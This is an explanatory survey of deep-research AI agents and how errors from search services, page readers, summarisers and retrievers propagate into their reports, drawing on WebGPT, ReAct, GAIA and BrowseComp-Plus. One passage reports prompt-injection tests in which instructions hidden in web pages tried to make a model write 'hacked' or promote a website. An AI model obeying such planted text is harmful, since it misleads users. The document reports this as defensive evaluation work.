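# Deep-research agents and the tools they depend on: how errors in search, page reading, summaries and media conversion reach the answer

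## How a deep-research agent gets its information, and where the design came from (2021 to early 2025)

A deep-research agent is a language model that searches, reads and reasons over many steps before it writes an answer or a report. The user types a question, waits from a few minutes to half an hour, and receives several pages of prose with links to sources. Google launched a deep-research agent in December 2024, and OpenAI launched one in February 2025. *Deep Research Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists about fifty such systems that appeared between February 2024 and August 2025.

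The model in a deep-research agent can't access the web directly. It works from the search results, page text, image descriptions and error messages that its tools return. Other companies run many of these tools, and a page usually passes through several programs before reaching the model. If one of them drops a table row or fetches the wrong page, the mistake can end up in the finished report, with a citation next to it like everything else.

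Before agents, language models usually got outside text through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up passages and puts them in front of the question, and the model answers from them. Huang and colleagues see the main difference as the deep-research agent choosing what to do next instead of following a fixed pipeline. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, divide the agent's work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. The agent uses its tools during exploration, and can write the report only from what it retrieved then.

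### The loop

Wu, Tuo and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, write the agent's basic cycle in three lines, which in slightly simplified form are:

aₜ ~ π( · | q, hₜ)

oₜ = H(aₜ, hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here q is the user's question and hₜ is the history at step t, meaning everything the model has done and received so far. The model π gives each possible next action a probability and picks one, aₜ, such as a search. The harness H is the program around the model that keeps the history, carries out each action and returns the tool output oₜ, which can be text, the pixels of an image or an error message. The sign ⊕ appends the action and output to the history, and the next step starts from there. The loop stops when the model writes its answer or runs out of steps.

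Nothing in the third line checks oₜ. Whatever the tool returned stays in the history, so a wrong date from step 3 helps determine the query at step 4. The history also grows with every turn, while the context, which is all the text and images the model can see at a given step, has a limit. Builders of harnesses therefore shorten either the pages as they come in or the old turns later, and both methods can lose facts.

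Wu and colleagues give their agent four tools, for searching, opening a page or an image, finding a string in an opened page, and running Python code. The agent in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) has five: Google search, page extraction, code execution, image analysis and audio parsing. The last two are converters, models that turn an image, video or sound recording into text for the agent. Huang and colleagues distinguish agents that call a search service directly from agents that operate a browser, clicking and scrolling as a person would. Direct calls are faster and cheaper, but a browser works better on pages that generate their content when opened.

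### One fact on its way to a report

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a set of test questions for AI assistants. One task is to find the actual enrolment, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website, of a clinical trial on *H. pylori* in acne patients that ran from January to May 2018. The answer is 90. A person who knows the site can find it in a few minutes, but an agent has to carry the number through more steps than a reader might expect from the question.

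A query can find the trial's page only if a search company has already crawled the page and stored it in its index. The agent sends its query through a search API, a service that takes a query from a program and returns a ranked list of results. Each result has a title, an address and a snippet, which is a short text shown with the result. The snippet might contain the 90, but more often it will contain some other sentence, and the model has to judge from that whether the page is worth opening.

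A page reader opens the registry page. This tool fetches a web page or PDF and turns it into plain text or Markdown (text with simple marks for headings and tables). The registry's server may refuse the request, or may send a nearly empty page whose content loads only after a browser runs its scripts. Once the reader has the page, it extracts the content by removing menus, banners and buttons. A crude extraction rule can easily remove an enrolment count too, because the count sits in a small labelled field. Some builders assemble a page reader from free software and run it themselves, while others pay a company for each page.

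Many harnesses then pass the text to a summariser, a model that shortens a page before the agent sees it. The summariser is usually given a goal, such as "find the enrolment count". The agent's builder chooses this model and typically pays a model company to use it. Trial registries distinguish planned from actual enrolment, so a short, fluent summary can still be wrong if it confuses the two.

The harness puts the result into the context, and the agent's model writes the sentence that the user reads. The number in that sentence can come from a tool output or from parametric knowledge, which is what the model can answer from its training without tools. If the model presents a value as a finding when no tool returned it, that is fabrication. The model can also write that it lacks the evidence, which is abstention.

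Agents differ in how much of this chain one company controls. Google has its own search engine, models and product. By contrast, *Long Term Memory* (2024) describes Omne, an agent that used Microsoft's Bing for search, a file reader based on the parsing service LlamaParse, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview as its models. Omne's builders wrote the part that connected these.

### What can be wrong with a tool output

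Tool outputs go wrong in five main ways, and in each case the tool may or may not signal the fault. The table gives invented examples based on the acne trial.

| Fault | With a signal | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Missing: the needed fact is not there | The search returns "no results" | The search returns ten results, all about other trials |
| Partial: some of the content is gone | The page reader notes that it cut the text at a length limit | The enrolment field has vanished and the rest reads smoothly |
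| Altered by a model | The summary marks the figure as uncertain | The summary gives planned enrolment as actual enrolment |
| False: the source itself is wrong | The page carries a correction notice | A copy of the registry prints 80 |
| Failed: the tool did not do its job | An error code or a timeout message | A login page arrives in place of the trial page, as if the call had worked |

The categories are not sharply divided. A newspaper article that breaks off at a paywall, for example, could count as partial or failed. The columns matter more than the rows because a signal gives the model something to act on. It can try another page or tell the user that the registry was unreachable. The bottom right cell is a silent failure, in which the tool fails but returns something that looks usable, with no error signal. The model would have to detect the failure from the content alone.

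When benchmarks have tested tool faults at all, they have mostly tested faults that the tool reports. Gaia2, the 2025 successor to GAIA, adds controlled tool failures such as timeouts and API errors to see whether an agent recovers, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026).

### A toy calculation

Suppose the 90 has to survive five steps: the search returns the right page, the page reader fetches it, extraction keeps the field, the summariser keeps the figure, and the model copies it correctly into the report. Suppose also that each step, if the fact reaches it, passes the fact on with probability 0.95. These are made-up numbers. The fact then survives the whole chain with probability

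0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

If each of five steps independently keeps a fact intact 95% of the time, together they lose nearly a quarter of the facts. A report that rests on five such facts would have all of them intact only 28% of the time, since 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28.

Multiplying like this assumes that the steps fail independently, and there is no good reason to believe they do. A number in a scanned table, for example, is hard for both the page reader and the summariser. If each of the five steps loses 5% of the facts, the chain keeps 95% when they all lose the same facts and 75% when they all lose different ones. The true figure can lie anywhere between, and assuming independence gives about 77%, close to the low end.

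The agent can also try a second route to the same fact. If that route were fully independent, the chance that at least one of the two delivers the fact would rise from 77% to about 95%. But the routes usually aren't fully independent, because both pages go through the same page reader and summariser. The calculation also covers only losses, so it leaves out the copy of the registry that prints 80, which can pass through all five steps unchanged.

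### WebGPT and its collected quotes

The design is older than the products. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, December 2021) taught GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to answer questions using a text-only browser. By writing short commands, the model could send a query to Bing, click a link, scroll, go back, find a string in the page, and quote a passage. After every command it received new text containing the question, the part of the page at the current position and a summary of its past actions, and it had no other memory.

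Quoting was the most important command. When the model quoted a passage, the harness stored the extract with the page's title and domain. Once browsing ended, the model received only the question and the stored quotes to write its answer. It could no longer use anything else it had read, unless GPT-3 had already learned it in training.

The appendix on the browser shows that even then, pages went through a lot of processing before they reached the model. Nakano and colleagues used Mozilla's Readability.js to cut pages down to their main text, html2text to remove the remaining code, and pdfminer.six for PDFs. They replaced each image with its alt text, the short description that some websites supply, or with a bare marker if there was none. For other file types, errors and timeouts, the model received an error message. By the standards of the table above, these tools made it fairly easy to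 notice missing content, since even a picture without alt text left a marker.

An ordinary language model has not been trained to issue such commands, so the team collected around 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers. The best version of WebGPT produced 64 answers to each question, and a second model trained on the comparisons picked one. Judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Most of the questions came from Reddit, and judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted answers there 69% of the time.

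Nakano and colleagues thought that WebGPT also hallucinated (made false statements that look plausible) less than GPT-3. They cited earlier work in which retrieval had lowered the hallucination rate, but they did not test WebGPT's rate directly because their labelers had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. Labelers checked whether each claim was supported by a reference they considered reliable or by common knowledge. They were not required to find out whether the answer was true. This was a sensible way to make grading feasible, but because it judged answers against the collected quotes, a mistake from a convincing source would count as supported.

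The WebGPT paper identified several of these problems. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, better than GPT-3's, but it sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources. Asked whether people who dream of doing something and make a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The paper calls references "far from a panacea", since training on labelers' judgments rewards a model for picking quotes that labelers will find convincing, whether or not they reflect the evidence fairly. It also warns that citations make an answer look authoritative, and that people already tend to trust automated systems too much.

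### ReAct and the general loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) got a cycle similar to WebGPT's out of Google's PaLM-540B model with a handful of examples in the prompt, whereas WebGPT needed thousands of human examples. The name joins "reason" and "act". *ReAct* enlarged the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of language and an action from L is called a thought. A thought doesn't change the external environment or return tool output, but it goes into the history, so the model can write down what it still needs before searching for it.

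The tool's search function returned the first five sentences of an entity's Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page didn't exist. Its lookup function returned the next sentence that contained a given string. Yao and colleagues deliberately kept the tool weak so that the model would have to use reasoning to find information.

The ReAct paper compares 200 runs, sorted by hand, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Half the runs used ReAct and half used reasoning without tools, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Hallucinated facts or reasoning caused 56% of the wrong answers from reasoning without tools and 0% of ReAct's wrong answers. People understandably took this as a cure for hallucination, which the paper's abstract says the method "overcomes".

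In the same count, however, the search had returned nothing or nothing useful in 23% of ReAct's failures. Faulty reasoning, which includes repeating the same step over and over, accounted for 47% of its failures, compared with 16% without tools. Overall accuracy on HotpotQA was slightly lower with the tool (27.4%) than without it (29.4%). On Fever, where the task is to check claims against Wikipedia, the tool raised accuracy from 56.3% to 60.9%. The best results on both sets came from combining the two methods, for instance by falling back on parametric knowledge when ReAct had not found an answer within a few steps.

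With only fifty failures in each group, 23% is about a dozen runs. Still, Yao and colleagues noticed that a useless search disrupted the model's later reasoning and that the model struggled to recover, which is evidence against treating the steps of the chain as independent. Their list of failure types includes a search that finds nothing but not a tool output that is wrong. That omission was perhaps reasonable because Wikipedia was the only source.

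Their account of why the method works is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed its gains in AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the task, rather than to interleaving thoughts with actions. That objection applies to planning by prompted models, not to the loop itself. Later developers trained their models to run the loop directly, so the examples in the prompt mattered less.

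### GAIA, then and now

By late 2023 chat models could call search engines and run code, but it was unclear how well they did so. Mialon and colleagues wrote 466 questions that are conceptually simple but tedious to answer, each with one short answer that a program can check. Level 1 questions take at most about five steps and one tool. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. People got 92% right, taking from 6 minutes for the simplest questions to 17 for the hardest. GPT-4 with plugins, the tool extensions that OpenAI then offered, got 15% right overall and none of the Level 3 questions.

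Agents closed the gap with humans in under three years. Omne led the test set in October 2024 with 40.53%. OpenAI reported 67.36% for its deep-research model in February 2025, and Lenovo's *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (February 2026) reported 91.36%. An entry dated 3 June 2026 on the official GAIA leaderboard reached 93.36%, above the human score.

The top entries differ from what people typically use. The leaderboard records only each system's best run, and Steel.dev, which tracks the submissions, notes that the leading ones combine several companies' models. Single agents score lower on the 165 questions whose answers are public. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports 81.2% with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) reports 76.4% for the ordinary agent it used for comparison.

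Those public answers are a problem because an agent that searches the web can find them. Mialon and colleagues had expected the test to stay clean because its answers did not appear on the web in plain text. By the time OpenAI launched its agent, it had found the answers "widely leaked online" and blocked several websites during testing. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), whose agent scored 75.2%, reports a search of all the agent's stored runs for web addresses known to carry GAIA material.

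The harness matters about as much as the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a project to run many models in the same two harnesses. On the project's results page, *GAIA Benchmark*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at its high reasoning setting scores 64.2% in one harness and 35.8% in the other. Each figure comes from a single run, but chance is unlikely to explain a 28-point gap. A GAIA score therefore measures a model together with its harness and tools. It also covers only the final answer, and Mialon and colleagues stated that they did not aim to measure tool use in detail. When an agent misses the acne trial, the score does not show whether the index, the page reader or the model caused the error.

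### The first products, and what people expected of them

Google released Deep Research on 11 December 2024 as a feature of its Gemini assistant. According to Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, the system draws up a plan for the user to approve, searches, uses the interesting things it finds to start a new search, and repeats this several times before writing a report with links. This is the loop of 2022 with a much better model, Google's own search, and a context of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is large enough to hold many pages.

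OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025. *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a version of its o3 model that learned to browse by reinforcement learning, trying many research tasks and receiving rewards for good results. ReAct's first author, Shunyu Yao, is among the core contributors. OpenAI promised a "well-documented, verified answer" from hundreds of online sources in 5 to 30 minutes. Later in the announcement, it acknowledged that the model could still hallucinate, could fail to tell authoritative information from rumour, and often conveyed its uncertainty badly.

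The belief at the time was that access to sources would largely stop models from inventing things. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the product's safety document, says of hallucination that the model's heavy reliance on online search "is designed to reduce such errors". On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, deep research was indeed more accurate than earlier models and hallucinated less. Some of its apparent errors were correct answers, because the web was more up to date than the test's answers. But facts about well-known people are an easy case, because many pages repeat them, so one bad page does little harm.

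OpenAI considered false answers that start from a web page, but mainly as the result of attacks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a page, hoping the model will obey them. OpenAI tested whether such instructions could make the model write "hacked", for example, or recommend a particular website. The text attacks worked in 1.5% to 4% of cases before special training and in at most 0.5% afterwards. The tests did not include pages that simply state a wrong number without giving the model any instructions.

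The system card also reports that on the ambiguous part of a bias test, where the right choice is "Unknown", the model was correct only 63% of the time, because it was less willing than GPT-4o to say that it did not know. That test did not involve judging web pages, so it is weak evidence about research reports. But FutureSearch, a company that evaluated the product soon after its launch, similarly found that it often gave confident wrong answers when it should have admitted uncertainty, and that it frequently chose company blogs and pages built to rank well in search engines over authoritative sources.

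Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought it was the best tool of its type he had tried. He expected that readers could catch most hallucinations by checking the references, but he worried about crucial details that the searches missed, because readers would not find them even by following every link in the report.

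## Search tools: what the agent sees before it opens a page (2025–2026)

Builders of agents often treat search services as interchangeable when the services return plausible addresses and the agent scores about the same with each. Selvam and Ghosh (2026) describe this habit in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* before testing it, and other builders' papers show it in practice. The agent in *InfoAgent* (2025) sends most of its queries to Google and falls back on Brave and Bing when Google returns nothing. The forecasting method in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) can work with any search engine, but its builders chose Brave because each of the five alternatives they briefly tried filtered dates unreliably, returned only snippets or cost too much.

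Swapping search services is easy because a harness needs only a title, an address and a snippet for each result. A supplier can also force a swap by withdrawing its service. But services produce snippets in different ways. Some copy a few sentences from the page. The search tool in *InfoAgent* cuts each page into pieces of 128 tokens, picks the best few using keyword matching and two small models, and has GPT-4o-mini write a snippet from them. The agent receives both kinds of snippet in the same field, with nothing to indicate whether the page's author or a language model wrote the text.

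### Three search services on GAIA

*Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (Soni, Li and colleagues, June 2025) gave early evidence that the choice of search service affects how many questions an agent solves. The paper introduced OpenHands-Versa, a general agent that extends the coding agent OpenHands. It used a search API because CAPTCHAs often blocked it when it opened Google or Bing in a browser. Searches made up about 40% of its tool calls on GAIA, so Soni, Li and colleagues ran the 165 public questions with three different services. The agent solved 94 questions (56.96%) with Brave, 96 (58.18%) with Exa and 106 (64.24%) with Tavily.

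Soni and colleagues attribute the gap to where the text in the search results comes from. Brave took its snippets from the raw page, while Exa and Tavily supplied summaries written by a language model. These summaries often contained enough information that the agent didn't open the page, which also saved money because a full page takes up far more of the context than a search result. Tavily also supplied a model-written direct answer to the query, based on all the results. Soni and colleagues found this answer more accurate than the summaries of single pages and consider it one of the main reasons for Tavily's lead.

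A lead of twelve questions is small. The observed difference is 7.3 points, and its standard error would be about 5.4 points if the Brave and Tavily runs had used separate samples of questions. Both runs used the same questions, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but luck could still account for part of the difference. The explanation comes from reading the agent's runs, and running Tavily with its answers switched off would test it more directly.

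This convenience has a drawback. In the same runs, Soni and colleagues saw that the agent sometimes used incorrect summaries without checking them. One GAIA question asks who was prime minister in April 1977 of the first place named in the Book of Esther. The agent could have found the place in the book's opening lines, but it relied on an incorrect search summary, and everything it looked up afterwards concerned the wrong place. With such a service, a model that the agent's builder did not choose does some of the reading and summarising during the search call.

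### One fixed collection, two ways to search it

Search companies can change their index or ranking at any time without telling anyone, which weakens comparisons run on the live web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a fixed collection of documents. The team started from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it for web pages supporting every clue in the question. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for better ones, which left 830 questions. To make the search difficult, the team added pages that a Google search provider returned for simpler versions of the questions.

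The resulting collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of about six supporting documents per question. The agent gets one tool, which returns the top five documents for a query, each cut to its first 512 tokens. Only the retriever, the program that ranks the documents, changes.

One retriever was BM25, a keyword method from the 1990s. It scores a document d for a query q by adding up a contribution from each query word w:

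score(q, d) = Σ IDF(w) · f / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L/L̄))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and L̄ is the average length in the collection. IDF(w) gives rarer words more weight. k₁ controls how quickly repeating a word stops adding to the score, and b controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long documents. A document that shares no words with the query scores zero.

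The other was Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model. It turns the query and each document into long lists of numbers, and the retriever returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. This can match a query about "heart attacks" to a page that uses only the term "myocardial infarction".

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with embeddings | Searches with BM25 | Searches with embeddings |
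|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 | 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 | 6.0 |

Every model in the table did better with the embedding model than with BM25, and needed fewer searches. Citations were also better. With embeddings, 58.5% of the documents that GPT-4.1 cited were among the supporting ones, compared with 37% with BM25.

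Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents directly, and it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to find them with BM25. Most of its failures with BM25 therefore came from not having the evidence. The 512-token cut also contributed, since for 13.5% of the questions the answer appears in none of the shortened documents. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its accuracy with embedding-based search rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

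### The opposite result in SAGE

In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result to BrowseComp-Plus, which had appeared six months earlier and seemed to show that agents should use embeddings. They wrote 1,200 questions about scientific literature and collected 200,000 papers for the agent to search. Half the questions describe a single paper by its details, such as its number of authors, what one of its figures shows and which references it shares with another paper. They tested DR Tulu, an open-source deep-research agent, replacing its web search with one retriever at a time.

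With five results per search, DR Tulu found the right paper 75.8% of the time using BM25, 46.9% using the embedding model gte-Qwen2-7B, and 38.7% using ReasonIR, an embedding model trained for queries that need reasoning. The order was the same with ten results per search, although gte-Qwen2 came closer to BM25. On the other half of the questions, which ask for a range of background papers, BM25 and gte-Qwen2 performed about equally well.

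Hu and colleagues mainly blame the queries. Developers train embedding models on questions in ordinary sentences, but DR Tulu writes strings of keywords such as "RetinaQA knowledge base question answering ACL". BM25 handles these well because it only matches words. In one case, the agent was looking for a paper that uses heuristics informed by physics, and ReasonIR returned the wrong papers, which had "physics-informed" in their titles. Those titles then influenced the agent's next queries, which returned more such papers. BM25 avoided this drift because it kept matching the other words in the query.

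Query style can't be the whole explanation. In their appendix, they repeated the test with SearchR1-32B, an agent that writes its queries as natural sentences, and BM25 still found twice as many papers as gte-Qwen2 (35.0% against 17.5%). Document length probably matters too. The papers in SAGE are about twice as long as the documents in BrowseComp-Plus, and an embedding model has to compress each one into a single list of numbers. In BrowseComp-Plus, the answer often comes near the start of a document, and the embedding model read only the first 4,096 tokens, which may have helped it.

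Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* that two open-weight agents working on BrowseComp-Plus wrote queries like practised web searchers. They used keywords and exact phrases in quotation marks, such as "90+7" followed by "attendance 61700" for a question about a football match. This contradicts Hu and colleagues, who also suggest that agents on BrowseComp-Plus write more natural queries. The keyword style should have suited BM25 there too.

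The more likely cause was BM25's settings. Chen and colleagues had used the defaults, k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, which work for short texts. Suppose one page of average length contains a query word once, and a page ten times as long contains it five times. Relative to length, the word is twice as frequent on the short page. With the default settings, the fraction in the formula is 0.53 for the short page and 0.55 for the long one, so the long page ranks higher. With k₁ = 10 and b = 1, the fractions are 0.09 and 0.05, so the short page ranks higher. On a collection of web pages that vary greatly in length, the defaults therefore push long, rambling pages up the list.

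Meng and colleagues tried the second pair of settings with the open model gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy with BM25 rose from 25.9% to 50.6%, above the same agent's 42.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. They chose the settings using the test questions themselves, so the improvement is somewhat overstated, but they found that a wide range of values for k₁ worked well. When they split the documents into short passages, where length hardly matters, BM25 did best even with its default settings, at 57.2% against 41.7% for the embedding model. Adding a second model to re-rank the top 50 passages raised this to 68.9%, close to what GPT-5 had scored with embeddings.

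In the same study, rewriting the agent's keywords as a proper question significantly improved the embedding retrievers, which supports the query explanation too. So a retriever's quality depends on how the agent writes queries, how long the documents are and a couple of numerical ranking settings. Companies that sell search usually don't show customers any of their ranking settings.

### Found, but not opened

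Better ranking brings the right documents into the list, but the agent still has to pick them out. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) measured these steps separately. It partly corrects the earlier work on BrowseComp-Plus, in which Lin was also involved. GPT-5 scored 74.6% on the BrowseComp-Plus questions with tuned BM25, a longer list of results and separate tools for searching, browsing the list and reading a document, compared with 58.3% in the original BM25 run under the same grading. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 83.1%.

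For GPT-5.5, an average of 94.7% of the supporting documents appeared somewhere in the result lists. The agent saw extracts from 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. The 94.7% figure overstates how well the search tool worked, because each list had up to 1,000 documents and the agent initially saw only five. An agent also doesn't need every supporting document to answer a question. Still, making the lists longer stopped helping fairly soon. In runs with GPT-5.4, going from 5 results to 1,000 raised the share of supporting documents in the lists from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share the agent looked at never went above 74.7%.

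Some of the difference between models comes from what they do after finding a wrong candidate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8% with the same tools. Hsu and colleagues noticed that it often kept researching the wrong candidate, whereas GPT-5.5 tended to drop it and go back to the original clues.

### One frozen agent, three commercial services

BrowseComp-Plus and SAGE use retrievers that researchers can inspect. Selvam and Ghosh applied a similar idea to commercial services. They fixed the model (GPT-5.4), the prompt, the ten-round limit and the page reader, and changed only the search service (Brave, Tavily or Firecrawl). The agent saw up to ten results per search and could then answer, search again or open a page. Selvam and Ghosh call the result list a "decision surface" because it is the only information the agent has when it makes that choice.

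The 100 questions came from SealQA-Hard, a set of 254 questions for which ordinary search results tend to conflict or don't help. Tavily ran without the generated answers that Soni and colleagues had found so useful, and Brave returned extra snippets for each result. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, was given the correct answer and judged separately whether each search result and each opened page had enough text to answer the question. One of the two researchers checked 180 of these judgments without seeing which service the text came from, and agreed with 94% of those that were clear enough to assess.

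The agent got 25 questions right with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl, so the services were about equal on the usual test of correct answers. But their result lists differed. Before the agent opened any pages, Brave's lists contained enough evidence to answer 30 of the questions, compared with 16 each for Tavily and Firecrawl. Opening pages provided enough evidence for 3 more questions with Brave, 8 with Tavily and 3 with Firecrawl.

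Brave leads partly because it returns more text. The agent received a median of about 7,800 tokens of search results per question from Brave, 5,900 from Tavily and 2,700 from Firecrawl. Firecrawl covered the most questions per thousand tokens. On the opening search, Tavily's top result supported the right answer most often, for 9 questions, compared with 5 for Brave and 2 for Firecrawl. An agent that always opens the top result would therefore probably do better with Tavily, while one that reads snippets carefully might do better with Brave.

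Selvam and Ghosh sorted the 300 runs by whether the search results showed sufficient evidence and by what the agent opened. The table gives the number of runs, with the number of correct answers in brackets.

| Case | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence shown, and the agent opened a page that showed it ("smart") | 3 (3) | 3 (1) | 3 (1) |
| Evidence shown, but the agent opened none of those pages ("missed") | 27 (11) | 13 (7) | 13 (7) |
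| No evidence shown, but the agent opened at least one page ("blind") | 54 (11) | 67 (16) | 72 (18) |
| No evidence shown, and the agent opened nothing ("no-op") | 16 (0) | 17 (1) | 12 (0) |

The name "missed" is a little harsh, because the agent may have read the answer in the snippet and had no need to open the page. Of those 53 runs, 25 ended in a correct answer. Across the three services, the agent was right in 30 of the 62 runs where the results showed the evidence, and in 46 of the 238 where they didn't. Some of that difference must come from easier questions having better snippets.

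The table also helps explain how such different evidence could lead to the same score. Opening pages revealed sufficient evidence in only 14 of the "blind" runs, but 45 "blind" runs ended in a correct answer. Including the one "no-op" run that was answered correctly, at least 32 of the 76 correct answers came without any single result or page that the judge considered sufficient. The agent may have pieced some of them together from several pages, which a judge looking at one page at a time would miss. Others may have come from what the model learned in training. In either case, a correct answer is weak evidence that the search service worked well.

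When a snippet contained the evidence, other snippets often pointed to a different answer. One question asks how many times Blake Shelton won as a coach on the television contest *The Voice* from 2015 until he left in 2023. A Brave snippet listed the five relevant seasons, but nearby snippets gave his overall total of nine wins, and the agent answered nine without opening a page. It made the same mistake with the other two search services. Another question asked for the longest continuous border between two countries. The top result was about Canada and the United States, whose border is longer in total but has a gap. The agent chose it over lower-ranked results that correctly named Kazakhstan and Russia.

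The services also led to correct answers on different questions. The agent got 10 questions right with all three services, 12 with exactly two and 22 with only one. In total, it answered 44 questions correctly with at least one service, 18 more than with the best single service. Running all three would not be enough to gain those 18, because a builder would have to know the correct answer to know which of the three to trust. Some of the variety could also be chance. The agent might well answer a few questions on a second run with Brave that it missed on the first, and we can't tell how many without repeated runs.

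With only 100 questions, the 95% interval for the difference in correct answers between Brave and Tavily runs from −9 to +9, so either service could really be several points better. Brave's 14-question lead over Tavily in visible evidence is more certain, with an interval of 4 to 24. The services were tested one after another on the morning of 17 May 2026, in the order Brave, Tavily, Firecrawl, so anything that changed on the web or at the companies during those two hours would look like a difference between services. The questions are also unusually hard, because they were chosen as ones that search results handle badly.

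### Answering from the snippet

The "missed" cases raise the question of how much an agent loses by not opening the page. Snippets are useful. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes an agent that sees section headings with a 25-token extract chosen to fit the query. Removing the extracts lowered its accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points on three collections, and the agent's extra searches did not make up the loss.

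An agent can make errors when it relies on search snippets instead of opening the pages. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained. On 8 August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, received 18 results, opened none and wrongly said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had replaced Chriss on 1 March.

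Using OpenAI's own search, Luna answered without opening a page 53.6% of the time. When Walters and colleagues gave it a fixed list of ten Brave results and let it open them, the figure was 9.9%, so the amount it reads seems to depend heavily on the search tool. Other models given the same fixed lists answered without opening a page between 2.6% and 76% of the time. Across all of them, answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened. For sports facts, which can go out of date when players change clubs, the open-weight models' figures were 20.2% and 2.1%.

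Models might skip the page more often on questions they would get wrong anyway, so these percentages don't prove that skipping causes the errors. A smaller experiment provides stronger evidence. Google's open model gemma-4-31b accepted an outdated claim about a player in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the right Wikipedia page in the list, and it opened no page in any of those 14. When the same page was in the prompt, it accepted none. The much smaller qwen3-8b improved only from 16 errors in 49 to 8, so for some models reading the page prevents only half of the errors.

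Some wrong answers occur when the search never returned the right page. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports tests in which agents received a wrong hint along with the question. Qwen3.5 went along with the hint in ten answers. In eight of them, its search had returned the page with the correct answer, but it had opened that page in only three of those eight. Nemotron went along with the hint 21 times, and its searches had never returned the page with the correct answer. The numbers are small, but they show why a builder should check the result lists before deciding what to fix. A better search service might have helped Nemotron but would have done little for most of the Qwen3.5 cases.

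Agents also choose between results by website name. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) tested 12 models on searches for products, hotels and academic papers, rotating the order of the results so that position could not explain the choice. All 12 favoured some sites over others in every category, and largely the same ones. For instance, most favoured Booking.com and half avoided Expedia, even when the hotels met the same requirements.

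They then compared pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other. When the agent picked exactly one of the two, it picked the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a favoured site and the better one from a disliked site, and 2% of the time if the sites were the other way round. Choosing a hotel is a different task from checking a fact, but the pattern also held for academic papers. When Song and colleagues kept a result's title and text but changed the site it appeared to come from, the models chose it more often when that site was a favoured one.

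## Search and page access that suppliers withdraw, block or charge for (2025–2026)

Choosing the best search service helps only while that service stays on sale and works the same way, and an agent's builder usually controls neither. A search company charges for each call and limits how many calls a customer can make in a given time (a rate limit). It can change its index or prices without warning, or stop selling the service. Website owners can also block programs from fetching their pages. Several such changes happened between mid-2025 and late 2026.

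### Microsoft retires the Bing Search APIs

On 12 May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would end its Bing Search APIs on 11 August, giving developers about 90 days to move. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* quotes the notice, which said that existing instances would be "decommissioned completely" and that new customers could not sign up. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Retires Bing Search APIs; Pushes Azure AI Agents* (2025) quotes a March blog post in which a developer complained that Microsoft had stopped customers from creating new Bing API resources from one day to the next.

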